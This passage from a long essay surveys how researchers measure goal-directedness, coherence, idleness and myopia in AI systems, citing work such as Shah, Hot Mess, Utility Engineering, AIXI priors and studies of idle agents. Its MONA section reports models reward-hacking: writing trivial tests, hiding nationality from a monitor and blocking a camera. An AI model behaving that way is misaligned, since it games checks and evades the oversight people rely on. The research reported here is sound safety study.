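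### What coherence does and doesn't prove

Another argument that intelligence leads to goals relies on theorems about rational choice. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with a banana, she pays a penny to swap it for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana. She has a banana again but is three pence poorer. Results such as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem extend this idea to gambles. Anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome.

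Some people concluded that a highly intelligent machine would not leave itself open to such losses, so it would maximise expected utility and pursue its goal relentlessly. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), objects to the last step, because every possible policy maximises some utility function. Given any policy, one can write:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

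Suppose a utility function gives a system one point each time it does what a given policy would do, based on everything the system has done and observed so far. Over a hundred steps the policy collects a utility of 100, and anything that acts differently collects less. One of Shah's examples is a robot that twitches at random. It perfectly maximises the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, and no sequence of trades can exploit it. But it isn't pursuing anything in the ordinary sense.

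Shah also responds to the objection that a twitching robot isn't intelligent. He says a system might contain an accurate model of the world and of how to change it, without that model influencing the system's behavior. Such a system would be an extreme case of unused capacity. He agrees that nobody would build one, but says this is a fact about people and has nothing to do with the theorems. He disputes the claim that we can infer goals from intelligence alone. He finds it more plausible that people are especially likely to build goal-directed systems, but treats that as a separate claim.

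Most of the replies accept the proof and look for a weaker connection. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important link between consistent preferences and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is a pressure toward such behaviour, not a logical implication. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, and leaves open whether the pressure is strong enough to matter.

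Simplicity might partly connect high capability to the pursuit of goals. Shah's utility function is as complicated as the policy itself, so it would score almost nothing on Kosoy's measure. Training might also help connect them. When developers reward a system for how a task turns out, they penalise policies that go round in circles, even if circling maximises some strange utility function. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on how people build and train AI systems, as Shah said such arguments would have to.

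Soares and Gwern therefore need the premise that the work people most want done will, through training or competition, produce systems that care about outcomes beyond the task at hand. Drexler and Bengio deny this, but they need the premise that people can divide such work into limited tasks or questions without losing so much performance that rivals using agents do better. Both premises are empirical. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asserts that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that companies are trying to make their systems agentic because customers want it. These efforts make goal-seeking systems more likely whether or not the first claim is true. They also make that claim harder to test, because when a system becomes both more able and more driven,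 its developers may have worked on each separately.

### How consistent are capable systems?

Several researchers have studied whether more capable systems behave more coherently. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, ran a small, informal survey about machine learning models, animals, people and organisations. He told one group of judges to rank them by intelligence, considering capability and ignoring, as far as possible, how effectively the entity used it. A separate group ranked them by coherence, judging how well a single, fixed set of goals explained the entity's behaviour. Overall, the more intelligent an entity seemed to the first group, the less coherent it seemed to the second.

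The survey is unusual in explicitly asking judges to assess capacity apart from its use, but it measured their impressions. An ant has a small repertoire of behavior that biologists can describe in terms of survival and reproduction, while a human has many projects that can seem to an observer to conflict. The judges may have been responding to the number of goals an entity has, and an entity can pursue many goals quite effectively.

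*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), of which Sohl-Dickstein is a co-author, replaces impressions with a calculation. The researchers gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

Incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10. One model always answers 12, while another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4. The first model's incoherence is 0 because its error is always the same. The second's is 1 because its answers average to 10, so all of its error is scatter.

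Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to science questions, programming tasks and other tests. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but in several cases they were less coherent on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues expect that capable systems will fail more often through unpredictable accidents than through steady pursuit of the wrong goal.

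This is evidence against the simple view that consistency and the ability to do long tasks increase together. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 6, incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.6 although the larger model's answers vary far less. The measure also covers only errors, so it leaves out what Soares's argument is about, which is how systems succeed. A low score doesn't prove that a model has a goal either, since a model that has learned a false fact will repeat the same mistake without pursuing anything.

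Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a more worrying result by a different method. They asked language models which outcome they preferred in many pairs drawn from hundreds of outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome. If a model's answers are haphazard, no set of utilities will predict them well. The fit was better for models with greater general ability. Circular preferences, like those of the woman with the fruit, also became rare, and their probability fell below 1 per cent in the largest models.

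These results don't contradict the findings on incoherence. A model can rank outcomes consistently when asked and still make erratic mistakes in a long programming task. Mazeika and colleagues measured the consistency of stated preferences, which doesn't by itself show whether a model will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. A person may consistently rank world peace above a good lunch, for example, and do nothing to promote peace. They came closer to measuring pursuit by giving models open-ended decisions, where the larger models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Even then, the models only responded to decisions that someone had presented to them.

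### An observation that would divide the sides

None of these studies measures whether a system that can complete long tasks on request also pursues things that nobody requested, which is the question in dispute. An evaluator would have to track, across several generations of models, both the length and difficulty of the tasks each model completes when asked and how much it pursues outcomes unprompted. To measure unprompted pursuit, the evaluator could give a model tools but no instructions, or cancel a task halfway, and then vary the circumstances to see whether the model steers towards the same outcome each time.

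If capability on long tasks kept rising while unprompted pursuit of goals stayed flat, that would be strong evidence for Drexler and Bengio's side. If the two rose together, that would be weaker evidence for Soares's side, because developers might have trained for initiative as well as skill. Comparing equally capable models with different training would help show whether the pursuit came from capability itself or from training for initiative. Scattered reports of agents taking unrequested steps can't replace such a comparison, since they usually omit how often less capable models did the same in the same setting.

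Soares could accept a flat line and keep his definition of wanting, because a model that gets around obstacles on an assigned task already wants something in his sense. But he would have to stop inferring that such a model will resist being switched off. One critic of his post predicted that AI systems would manage long tasks, such as writing novels with foreshadowing, without any general goal that persisted across situations. Others replied that the two sides had no agreed way to measure how "tool-like" a system is, so they could check whether a system wrote such novels but not whether it lacked a general goal.

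## How measures treat a system that does nothing

An evaluator who gives a model tools but no instructions may find that it does nothing. This is hard to interpret, because a system can be inactive for at least five reasons. It may be switched off, running without a goal, or waiting for something to happen. It may also have a goal that is best served by doing nothing, or be trying to act while something prevents it. An observer sees the same inactivity in each case, but how the system would respond to a change in its situation depends on the reason.

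### Five reasons for inactivity

The chess engine on a disk in a drawer does nothing until someone runs it. A program that predicted the result of every move but had no rule for preferring one result to another would be running, but without a goal. Shah's imagined system, whose accurate model of the world never influences its behaviour, would also be running without a goal.

A waiting system will act once some condition is met. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an AI agent that starts work unprompted when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. It chooses tasks from built-in routines, and a preset policy limits it to inspecting, reporting, making tools and doing maintenance that it can undo. Until the 30 minutes have passed, an observer might be unable to tell it from an agent that will never start.

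A system may also be computing while it waits. AI agents often wait for a tool, such as a web search, to return its result. *IdleSpec* (2026) presents a method that drafts possible plans during the wait and stops when the result arrives. The drafting changes nothing outside the program, though it may use a good deal of the agent's ability.

A trading program may keep its shares because it calculates that the fees for selling them would exceed the gain. It is pursuing a goal, and doing nothing is its best move.

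A reader replying to Yudkowsky's post on optimization power imagined a vastly intelligent AI running on a disk. It has electricity and all kinds of sensors but no internet connection, no contact with people and no robot arm, so it can only think about what it would do if it could act. The reader objected that a definition based on steering the world would not count this AI as intelligent at all, so the definition needs to account for power as well as intelligence.

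### Three solvers and a puzzle

Suppose a puzzle has eight possible outcomes, worth 1 to 8 points, and each is equally likely by chance. A strong solver that is switched on always scores 8. An identical solver is switched off, so its outcome is left to chance. A weaker solver is switched on and scores 7 or 8 equally often.

The table compares the solvers on three measures. The available score is the average each solver would get if it were running and performing as well as it can. The bits are Yudkowsky's measure of how improbably good a result is, averaged over many runs. The share of capacity used is the ratio Everitt and colleagues use for goal-directedness, with the chance average of 4.5 points as the random return.

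| Solver | Available score | Average bits exerted | Share of capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, working | 8 | 3 | (8 − 4.5)/(8 − 4.5) = 1 |
| Strong, switched off | 8 | about 1.09 | (4.5 − 4.5)/(8 − 4.5) = 0 |
| Weak, working | 7.5 | 2.5 | (7.5 − 4.5)/(7.5 − 4.5) = 1 |
| **Order** | Both strong solvers tie, ahead of the weak one | Strong, then weak, then switched off | Both working solvers tie, ahead of the one switched off |

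The available score is the right measure for choosing which solver to buy, since a buyer can switch a machine on. The bits measure what the solvers have done so far. The ratio is useful for deciding whether to look for a better solver or get more out of the present one.

A machine that is switched off averages more than 1 bit because lucky outcomes earn bits and no outcome scores below zero. From the worst outcome to the best, the eight scores are 0, 0.19, 0.42, 0.68, 1, 1.42, 2 and 3 bits, and their average is about 1.09. For a puzzle with only two equally likely outcomes, the average from chance would be 0.5 bits, and it approaches 1.44 as the number of outcomes grows.

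One remedy is to subtract the chance average, which leaves 1.91 bits for the strong solver, 1.41 for the weak one and 0 for the one that is switched off. Garrabrant's measure needs no such correction. It is the smallest change to the chance probabilities that would make the average result as good as the solver's. The switched-off solver scores 0 because chance already matches its average result, while the strong solver scores 3 bits and the weak one about 1.6.

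A single run can still mislead, because one time in eight the switched-off solver's puzzle will end on 8 and score the full 3 bits. Repeating the test soon shows the difference, since the chance of five such results in a row is 1 in 32,768.

The confined AI is like a strong solver running with its controls disconnected. It also leaves the result to chance, so its average is about 1.09 bits. The other two measures depend on what the evaluator holds fixed. If she assumes working controls, its available score is 8 and its ratio is 0. If she takes its situation as it is, its available score is 4.5 and its ratio is zero divided by zero. Everitt and colleagues' definition mentions "available resources", which fits the second reading better, because a system with no usable controls hasn't failed to use them. The reader's objection is therefore sound as a point about intelligence. But for someone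 who wants to know what the AI is doing to the world at present, its effect correctly shows that it is doing nothing.

### When inaction beats chance

The switched-off solver gets a ratio of 0 because doing nothing in the puzzle is the same as leaving it to chance. In other settings, doing nothing is much better than acting at random.

Suppose a factory machine makes 100 units an hour and its control panel has ten options. Nine would cut output to 50 units, and the tenth leaves the machine alone. A program that picked at random would average 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 units. A program that leaves the machine alone because it has calculated that this is best has a ratio of (100 − 55)/(100 − 55), or 1. It also scores about 3.3 bits, since only one option in ten does as well.

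A program that has crashed also leaves the machine alone, so it scores the same 3.3 bits, and it gets the same ratio if the evaluator credits it with the same capabilities. Changing the baseline from random action to the program's absence removes this undeserved credit, but also the credit that the careful program deserves. The machine would still make 100 units without either program, so both score zero bits and their ratios are undefined. To distinguish the two programs, the evaluator has to change the situation so that leaving the machine alone is no longer best.

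### The guard on a quiet night

A night guard in a gallery has to act only when something goes wrong. Suppose a painting has a 10 per cent chance of surviving a fire without her and a 90 per cent chance with her. If there is a fire and the painting survives, the result counts as about 3.3 bits of optimization. On a night without a fire, the painting survives whether she is there or not, so her effect is zero. If there is a fire on one night in a hundred, on average, she saves only 0.008 paintings per night. There is also more than a one in three chance that a hundred nights will pass without a fire, in which case her record will look the same as that of a guard who slept through all of them.

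A gallery guard may have an effect even when she does nothing, because burglars may stay away from a guarded gallery. If so, the baseline has to include the burglaries that would have happened without her. A bottle cap raises a similar difficulty, since it has its effect by just sitting there. *Defining optimization* suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of how a system behaves. That fits a solver that is switched on and off better than a guard, who is doing her job all night.

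An obvious way to test a guard is to cause a disturbance, such as a small, controlled fire. Flint's definition of an optimizing system calls for this kind of test because the definition depends on whether the system would return to its target after a disturbance. The test distinguishes a good guard, who puts out the fire, from one who is asleep. It also gives a result on the first night, without a long wait for a rare event, and repeating it gives an estimate of how much difference the guard makes.

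But the test covers only the disturbances that someone tries. An automatic sprinkler would pass the fire test as well as the guard, and only a different test, such as a break-in, would show that she can do more. A loud fire alarm might also wake a sleeping guard, so that the test produces the vigilance it is supposed to measure. The test may also leave her goal uncertain, because a guard who plans to steal the painting next week also has good reason to save it from a fire tonight.

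A failed test is even harder to interpret. The confined AI cannot put out a fire, even if its goal is to save the painting, and a capable program with no goal will let the painting burn. To learn what these systems could do, a tester has to change the systems themselves, for example by switching one on, giving it a goal or connecting it to the sprinklers. If only one of these changes gets a response, that is good evidence of why the system was inactive. As with Block's internal states, the change must not supply the ability itself.

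### An ideal agent that never acts

The trading program keeps its shares because it has calculated correctly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent can also stay inactive forever because of its initial beliefs, even if it reasons perfectly from them.

Their agent is AIXI, an idealised design by Hutter. It begins with a prior that gives a weight to every environment a program could generate. It updates those weights as it gains experience and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

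Leike and Hutter's construction can start from any policy that a computer can follow, including one of doing nothing. They describe an environment that behaves just as AIXI's ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, it gets a reward of zero from then on, which they call going to hell. They then build a "dogmatic" prior:

New prior = 1/2 × punishing environment + ε/2 × ordinary prior

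If ε, a small number, is 0.01, the agent considers the punishing environment 100 times as likely as the ordinary prior, which gives them probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.01. Rewards range from 0 to 1. If the agent acts, it expects a reward of 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward for acting is below 0.01. If it expects a reward of 0.3 from doing nothing, it will do nothing, even if acting would in fact bring a reward of 1.

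Experience doesn't correct the mistake. While the agent does nothing, the punishing environment predicts the same observations as the ordinary prior, so no observation can count against it. The agent would have to act to learn that acting isn't punished, but its prior gives acting a very low expected value. It will risk acting only if it comes to expect so little from doing nothing that it has little to lose.

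Judged by its own beliefs, this agent is using everything it has to pursue its goal. Whether it falls short of its capacity depends on whether its prior is part of that capacity. If it is, the agent is doing as well as it can, like the mouse with a cold that follows a misleading smell. If the prior is only a setting that someone could change, the agent has a lot of unused capacity.

The result is also a problem for Legg and Hutter's measure, because the choice of reference computer determines the weights of the environments. Leike and Hutter prove that, for a suitable reference computer, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible score. They also prove that AIXI, which gets the top score when the measure uses the same reference computer as AIXI, can get almost the lowest possible score when the measure uses a different one. One such measure gives nearly all the weight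 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever.

Even with an ordinary reference computer, a system that does nothing does not get the lowest score. Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, because an agent has to find out where the rewards are to avoid them. Suppose each environment has the same weight as its mirror image, in which rewards of 0 and 1 are swapped. A system that never acts gains in one exactly what it misses in the other, so it scores one half. A random policy also scores one half, although in the factory acting at random would halve production most of the time.

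Leike and Hutter regard the computers in their proofs as unnatural but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One suggestion is to allow a computer only if a short translator lets it run an ordinary computer's programs and another short translator lets the ordinary computer run its programs. The dogmatic computer does rather well on this test. If ε is 0.01, it needs a translator of no more than 7 bits to run the ordinary computer's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured policy, but doing nothing is very simple to describe. Leike and Hutter add that the test still depends on which computer someone picks as the ordinary one.

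These proofs show that an ideal reasoner can be inactive, but they give no reason to expect that real systems will start with such a prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the problem isn't limited to AIXI by adapting the construction to agents that consider other collections of environments. Making an agent explore more can solve the problem. One such design that Leike and Hutter discuss eventually learns to do well whichever reference computer it uses, but along the way it has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

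### Agents left without a task

Researchers have also left language models running with no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each. Each run had ten cycles, and after each one the software restarted the model with a record of its earlier messages and thoughts. The models could store notes and message a human operator, but could do little else.

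None of the models sat idle. In seven runs, the model set itself a project, in four it designed experiments on its own thinking, and in seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. Every run of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced a project, while every run of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. In one project, o3 devised a variant of a search method inspired by ants, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by tracing the program's steps, since it could not run the code. No model asked for greater capabilities or tried to keep itself running after the session.

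This is weaker evidence of spontaneous activity than it sounds. The prompt described each model as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The software also restarted the model whenever it finished. Szeider's results therefore show what different models choose to do when they are repeatedly told to do something, and some models chose fairly consistently. The results don't show that a model would start anything without being told to.

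In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The agents stacked blocks, climbed hills, laid out star patterns and bowled a rock at ten blocks arranged as pins. Here too the software prompted them to continue whenever they stopped, and in these runs a file described the agent as curious and easily bored. Some agents still took breaks. One built a model of a spiral galaxy, wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and then answered several prompts to continue with a single full stop.

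The agents also became more capable during their time on the island. When Cloos and colleagues later gave them four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, they generally did better than agents new to the island. Removing notes on a technique from an agent's memory made it worse at the task that needed that technique. A measure of progress towards those four goals could have missed much of what the agents gained before anyone set the goals.

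Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, found much less productive activity. They gave ten models, several of them small, the files of an imaginary public service, such as a hospital planning its staffing. Some prompts, such as "Do what you want", set no task. Each run lasted up to 50 turns. In 80.3 per cent of the runs without a task, the model wrote no file and continued until it reached the turn or time limit. Kozachek and Srivastava call these runs idle.

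The word fits only if writing files is what counts. Without a task, the models read the service's records in 96.9 per cent of runs, and over a quarter of all turns in the experiment went on rereading files. Most of the models' actions changed nothing. When the prompt told them to write a short summary of the files, 86 per cent of runs produced something, so inability to write a file was not the main obstacle. This doesn't show that the models could have done the harder work the files called for, such as settling a pending review or finding an error in a budget. With the summary task, they read the records in only half of the runs.

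The models' stated reasons suggest that "idle" covers several different cases. In 32.4 per cent of runs without a task, the model wrote that it needed an instruction. Some of these models may have been waiting, while others may have been unable to proceed as they otherwise would have, because they had no way to ask a user a question. In 0.8 per cent, the model wrote that the files should stay as they were, which suggests that it chose inaction deliberately. In 51.7 per cent, it wrote no file and gave neither reason. Models may not report the causes of their behaviour accurately, but their surroundings clearly affected what they wrote. When the set of files was almost empty and contained nothing to work on, only 1.2 per cent of runs included a request for instructions.

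Kozachek and Srivastava also kept the files fixed, so no new message arrived and no deadline passed during a run. This let them attribute each action to the model and its prompt, but as they acknowledge, it makes a model that responds to events look less active than it would be at work. A follow-up study could add a complaint or a staff shortage halfway through a run and test which idle models respond.

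Training may affect how active a model is without a task separately from its skill at assigned tasks. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), researchers let models explore three environments for up to 100 steps without a task, and measured what share of a set of important places, objects and situations they found. Training the small model Qwen3-4B to complete tasks reduced its average from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent. This is some evidence that training a model to complete tasks doesn't make it more active when it has none, although exploring an environment isn't the same as pursuing a goal in it.

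Inactivity can be a reason to choose a model. Kozachek and Srivastava's university needed an assistant to advise on admissions, and its data protection rules limited the choice to European models such as Apertus-8B and Mistral-Small. Apertus produced something in 90 per cent of the runs without a task, but in more than half of them it wrote only generic filler. The university chose Mistral, which produced something in just 3.3 per cent of the runs without a task, and none of whose files contained filler or contradicted the records.

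## How measures treat short-sighted and non-agentic systems

An idle system leaves its ability unused, while a myopic system acts but chooses its actions only by their near-term results. Myopia can have two causes. One chess program may take every piece it can because it can't see more than a move ahead. Another may be able to work out long sequences of moves but take every piece anyway, because its developers rewarded it for captures rather than wins. Both will fall into the same traps, but only the second could start winning without getting better at looking ahead.

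### One point now or ten later

Suppose a system can take 1 point now, which ends the game, or take nothing now and get 10 points at the next step. It takes the 1 point.

An evaluator must choose a goal before calculating the ratio that Everitt and colleagues use. If the goal is immediate reward, a random choice averages 0.5 and the best choice gets 1, so the system's ratio is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1. If the goal is total reward, a random choice averages 5.5 and the best choice gets 10, so the ratio is (1 − 5.5)/(10 − 5.5) = −1. The same choice gets the top score or scores well below chance depending on the horizon, which is how far into the future the evaluator counts rewards.

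The second figure assumes that the system can plan. If it can't connect its first choice with the later 10 points, it can't tell that waiting is better, and its best efforts may do no better than chance. The full-use return is then 5.5, and the ratio's denominator is zero. An evaluator could check whether the system can plan by asking it which option gives more points in total. If it answers correctly and still takes the 1 point, it has the foresight but isn't acting on it.

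MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the system the same score whichever goal the evaluator picks, unless she adds the optional minus sign for doing worse than chance. That score is 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. They also extend the measure to cases where nobody knows the goal, such as a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. In these cases, the observer tries a range of goals and keeps the one that best predicts the behaviour.

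One could estimate a horizon in the same way by varying the later reward. Suppose a point at the next step is worth a fraction d of a point now to a system. The system will give up 1 point now for a reward at the next step if d times that reward is more than 1. A system that won't wait for 10 points but will wait for 100 has a d between 0.01 and 0.1. If no reward is large enough to make it wait, either d is zero or the system can't plan.

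### Attempts to define myopia

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question it has been given, without regard to long-term consequences. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) treats myopia as one kind of partial agency, in which an agent optimizes through some channels of influence and ignores others. For example, when people's beliefs don't match the world, they are supposed to change their beliefs, not the world. A weather forecaster who predicted rain could improve her record by seeding the clouds, but nobody wants her to. Demski also counts an AI that leaves its off switch alone as a partial agent.

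He argues that some kinds of training produce partial agents by default. In supervised learning, developers give a network questions with known answers and adjust it after each one to make the right answer more likely. Suppose the network could give up 1 point on today's question to make tomorrow's easier and gain 10 points there. Today's adjustment weakens the parts of the network that gave up the point. Tomorrow's adjustment strengthens the parts that exploit the easier question, which may not be the parts that made it easier. The network therefore tends to lose this behavior, even though it would raise the total score. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, accounts for how earlier actions contribute to later rewards, so it can teach a system to give up a reward now for a larger one later.

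Demski calls these intuitions very rough and mentions exceptions. The same parts of the network might happen to do both jobs, so the manipulation could survive. A network might also contain a process with longer-term goals that gives short-sighted answers during training. A reader added that a system concerned only with the current question could still cheat by altering the computer's record of the right answer. Demski agreed and concluded that short-sightedness may be a weaker condition than not interfering with the world.

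He later suggested a more formal definition, based on how much weight a system gives each reward in each decision. A system is myopic if it gives the same reward different weights in decisions made at different times. In the game above, a fully myopic system gives the 10 points no weight in its first choice, but if it somehow reached the next step and had to act to collect them, it would give them full weight.

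This definition allows self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a widely trusted predictor must predict whether a bank will fail this week. If it predicts failure, customers will withdraw their money and the bank will certainly fail. If it predicts survival, it has a 95 per cent chance of being right. A predictor whose only goal is to answer this question correctly will therefore predict failure, and so cause the bank to fail, even though its horizon is only a week.

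Hubinger therefore wants a myopic system's objective to depend only on its output, not on what the output causes. But any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs, by scoring each output on what it would probably cause. Hubinger accepts this and would exclude scores calculated from consequences. Even then, a short horizon doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a system that wanted to do as much damage as possible in the next minute would also be myopic. *Open Problems in Myopia* points out that an agent can be myopic with respect to many goals, and that safety depends on which goal it is.

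Demski himself suspects that partial agency is a confused concept. He says it might be odd to call a myopic agent "partial" when it just prefers sooner rewards. For measurement, the question is which ratio to use. The system that takes 1 point has used its ability fully if the short horizon is part of its goal, but has most of its ability left over if the horizon restricts its pursuit of the total.

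### Using an overseer's foresight

A myopic system can still behave as if it were planning ahead if someone else does the planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method based on this idea, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA reward an action for different things:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

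MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be later. In the game with 1 or 10 points, an overseer who thought waiting was wise might give it an approval of 5. The system would compare 1 with 0 + 5, wait, and collect the 10 points. Its ratio for the total would rise from −1 to 1, although it would still give later rewards no weight.

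MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings. In two of them, they trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks, using the same rewards for MONA as for ordinary reinforcement learning.

In one programming task, the model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Its reward for the program depended on how many of those tests the program passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests. The model trained with MONA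 earned lower rewards and wrote better programs. The starting point was artificial, because Gemini could already do these problems well and the researchers had to tell it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

In the second task, the model removed an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan, using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to pass on the nationality in a form that the monitor missed, and scored higher than was possible without that information. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model got about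 the best score possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance. The monitor seems to have mattered little, because the results were much the same in one run where the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality.

The third setting was a simulated grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers wanted the system to push one box into the hole, where the camera would detect it and end the episode. The system earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. By blocking the camera with one box, it could push both in and collect twice the reward. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the training optimized. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the system pushed in a single box, and with longer horizons it was more likely to block the camera. When they added errors to the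 overseer's approval, the system needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, it could do so at some horizon without blocking the camera.

A further experiment on the loan task replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the final decision. The training was still myopic, but the model learned to convey the nationality to the copy. A short horizon helps only if the consequences of an action can't affect its reward by another route.

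These experiments give some support to separating what a system can do from what its training makes it pursue. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both kinds of training led the model to try multi-step hacks in the programming task, but MONA didn't reinforce them. The thorough tests showed that the MONA model was the better programmer, though an evaluator who looked only at rewards would have judged it the weaker one.

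MONA can make good actions harder to learn when the overseer doesn't recognise them as good. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a move AlphaGo made against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move in advance, so a system trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions and prints stored answers, and it doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, but think that much more capable ones may need it.

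### Agent or device?

If someone changes the game with 1 or 10 points so that waiting no longer earns anything, and doesn't tell the overseer, the myopic system will keep waiting because it follows her opinion of the result. This makes it unclear whether the system is pursuing the points at all, and researchers have proposed two quite different tests for such cases.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask which description better predicts what a system does. A device follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, while an agent chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. If the two descriptions are equally likely at the start, then:

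P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

One test compared two descriptions of a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device description had the triangle react to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. The agent description had it head for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description gave its path a probability more than 200 million times higher than the agent description did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description gave the higher probability, by a factor of about 940. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, instead of the 36 it needed, still counted as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach through simple reactions.

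Whether a system counts as an agent or a device depends on which descriptions the observer considers. When the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to another, the device description beat that of an agent with a fixed goal but lost to that of an agent that could change goals. A triangle that followed the walls counted as a device, though one might say that it wanted to avoid them. The experiment didn't test that goal because the only goals it included were the four balloons. Orseau and colleagues accept that their answer is subjective and depends on what the observer knows.

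*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. One example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, and the mouse slips the wrong way 25 per cent of the time. If it heads right, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it slipped 75 per cent of the time, that probability would fall to 0.3. A mouse that learned of the change and began heading left would be an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

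Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's method uses only what a system actually does, so it may wrongly classify the rock as an agent. The method would also have trouble with Block's machine, whose stored replies look like those of someone with a purpose. Kenton and colleagues' own test goes beyond actual behaviour, but MacDermott and colleagues note that it gives only a yes or no. It also requires someone to label beforehand which variables describe events and which describe the rules that produce them.

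### A thermostat, a route planner and a text predictor

On Orseau's test, a thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is colder than the setting" is about as simple a description as "keep the room close to the setting", and neither predicts its behavior much better. The thermostat alone fails Kenton's test, because if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on and make a cold room colder. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues similarly think that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the finished policy is not an agent but the training process that produced it is.

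A route planner looks more like an agent on the first test. Listing its route for every pair of addresses would take an enormous table, whereas "find the fastest way there" predicts nearly all of them. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the part of AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. It only reacts to the board, but its goal of winning is far simpler to state than the long list of numbers inside it. A goal can therefore be a useful description of a route planner, but that doesn't show that the planner would act to get a driver to her destination.

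The result of Kenton's test depends on what counts as the planner's action. If the action is choosing roads on a map, the planner passes, because it picks other roads when it receives new travel times. But if the action is displaying directions, the test also has to consider how drivers respond to them. Suppose drivers start turning left whenever the screen tells them to turn right. An ordinary planner fails, because it goes on displaying the correct directions and the drivers get lost. If developers trained a planner on the journeys drivers actually completed, it would learn to display the opposite directions, so the planner together with its training would pass.

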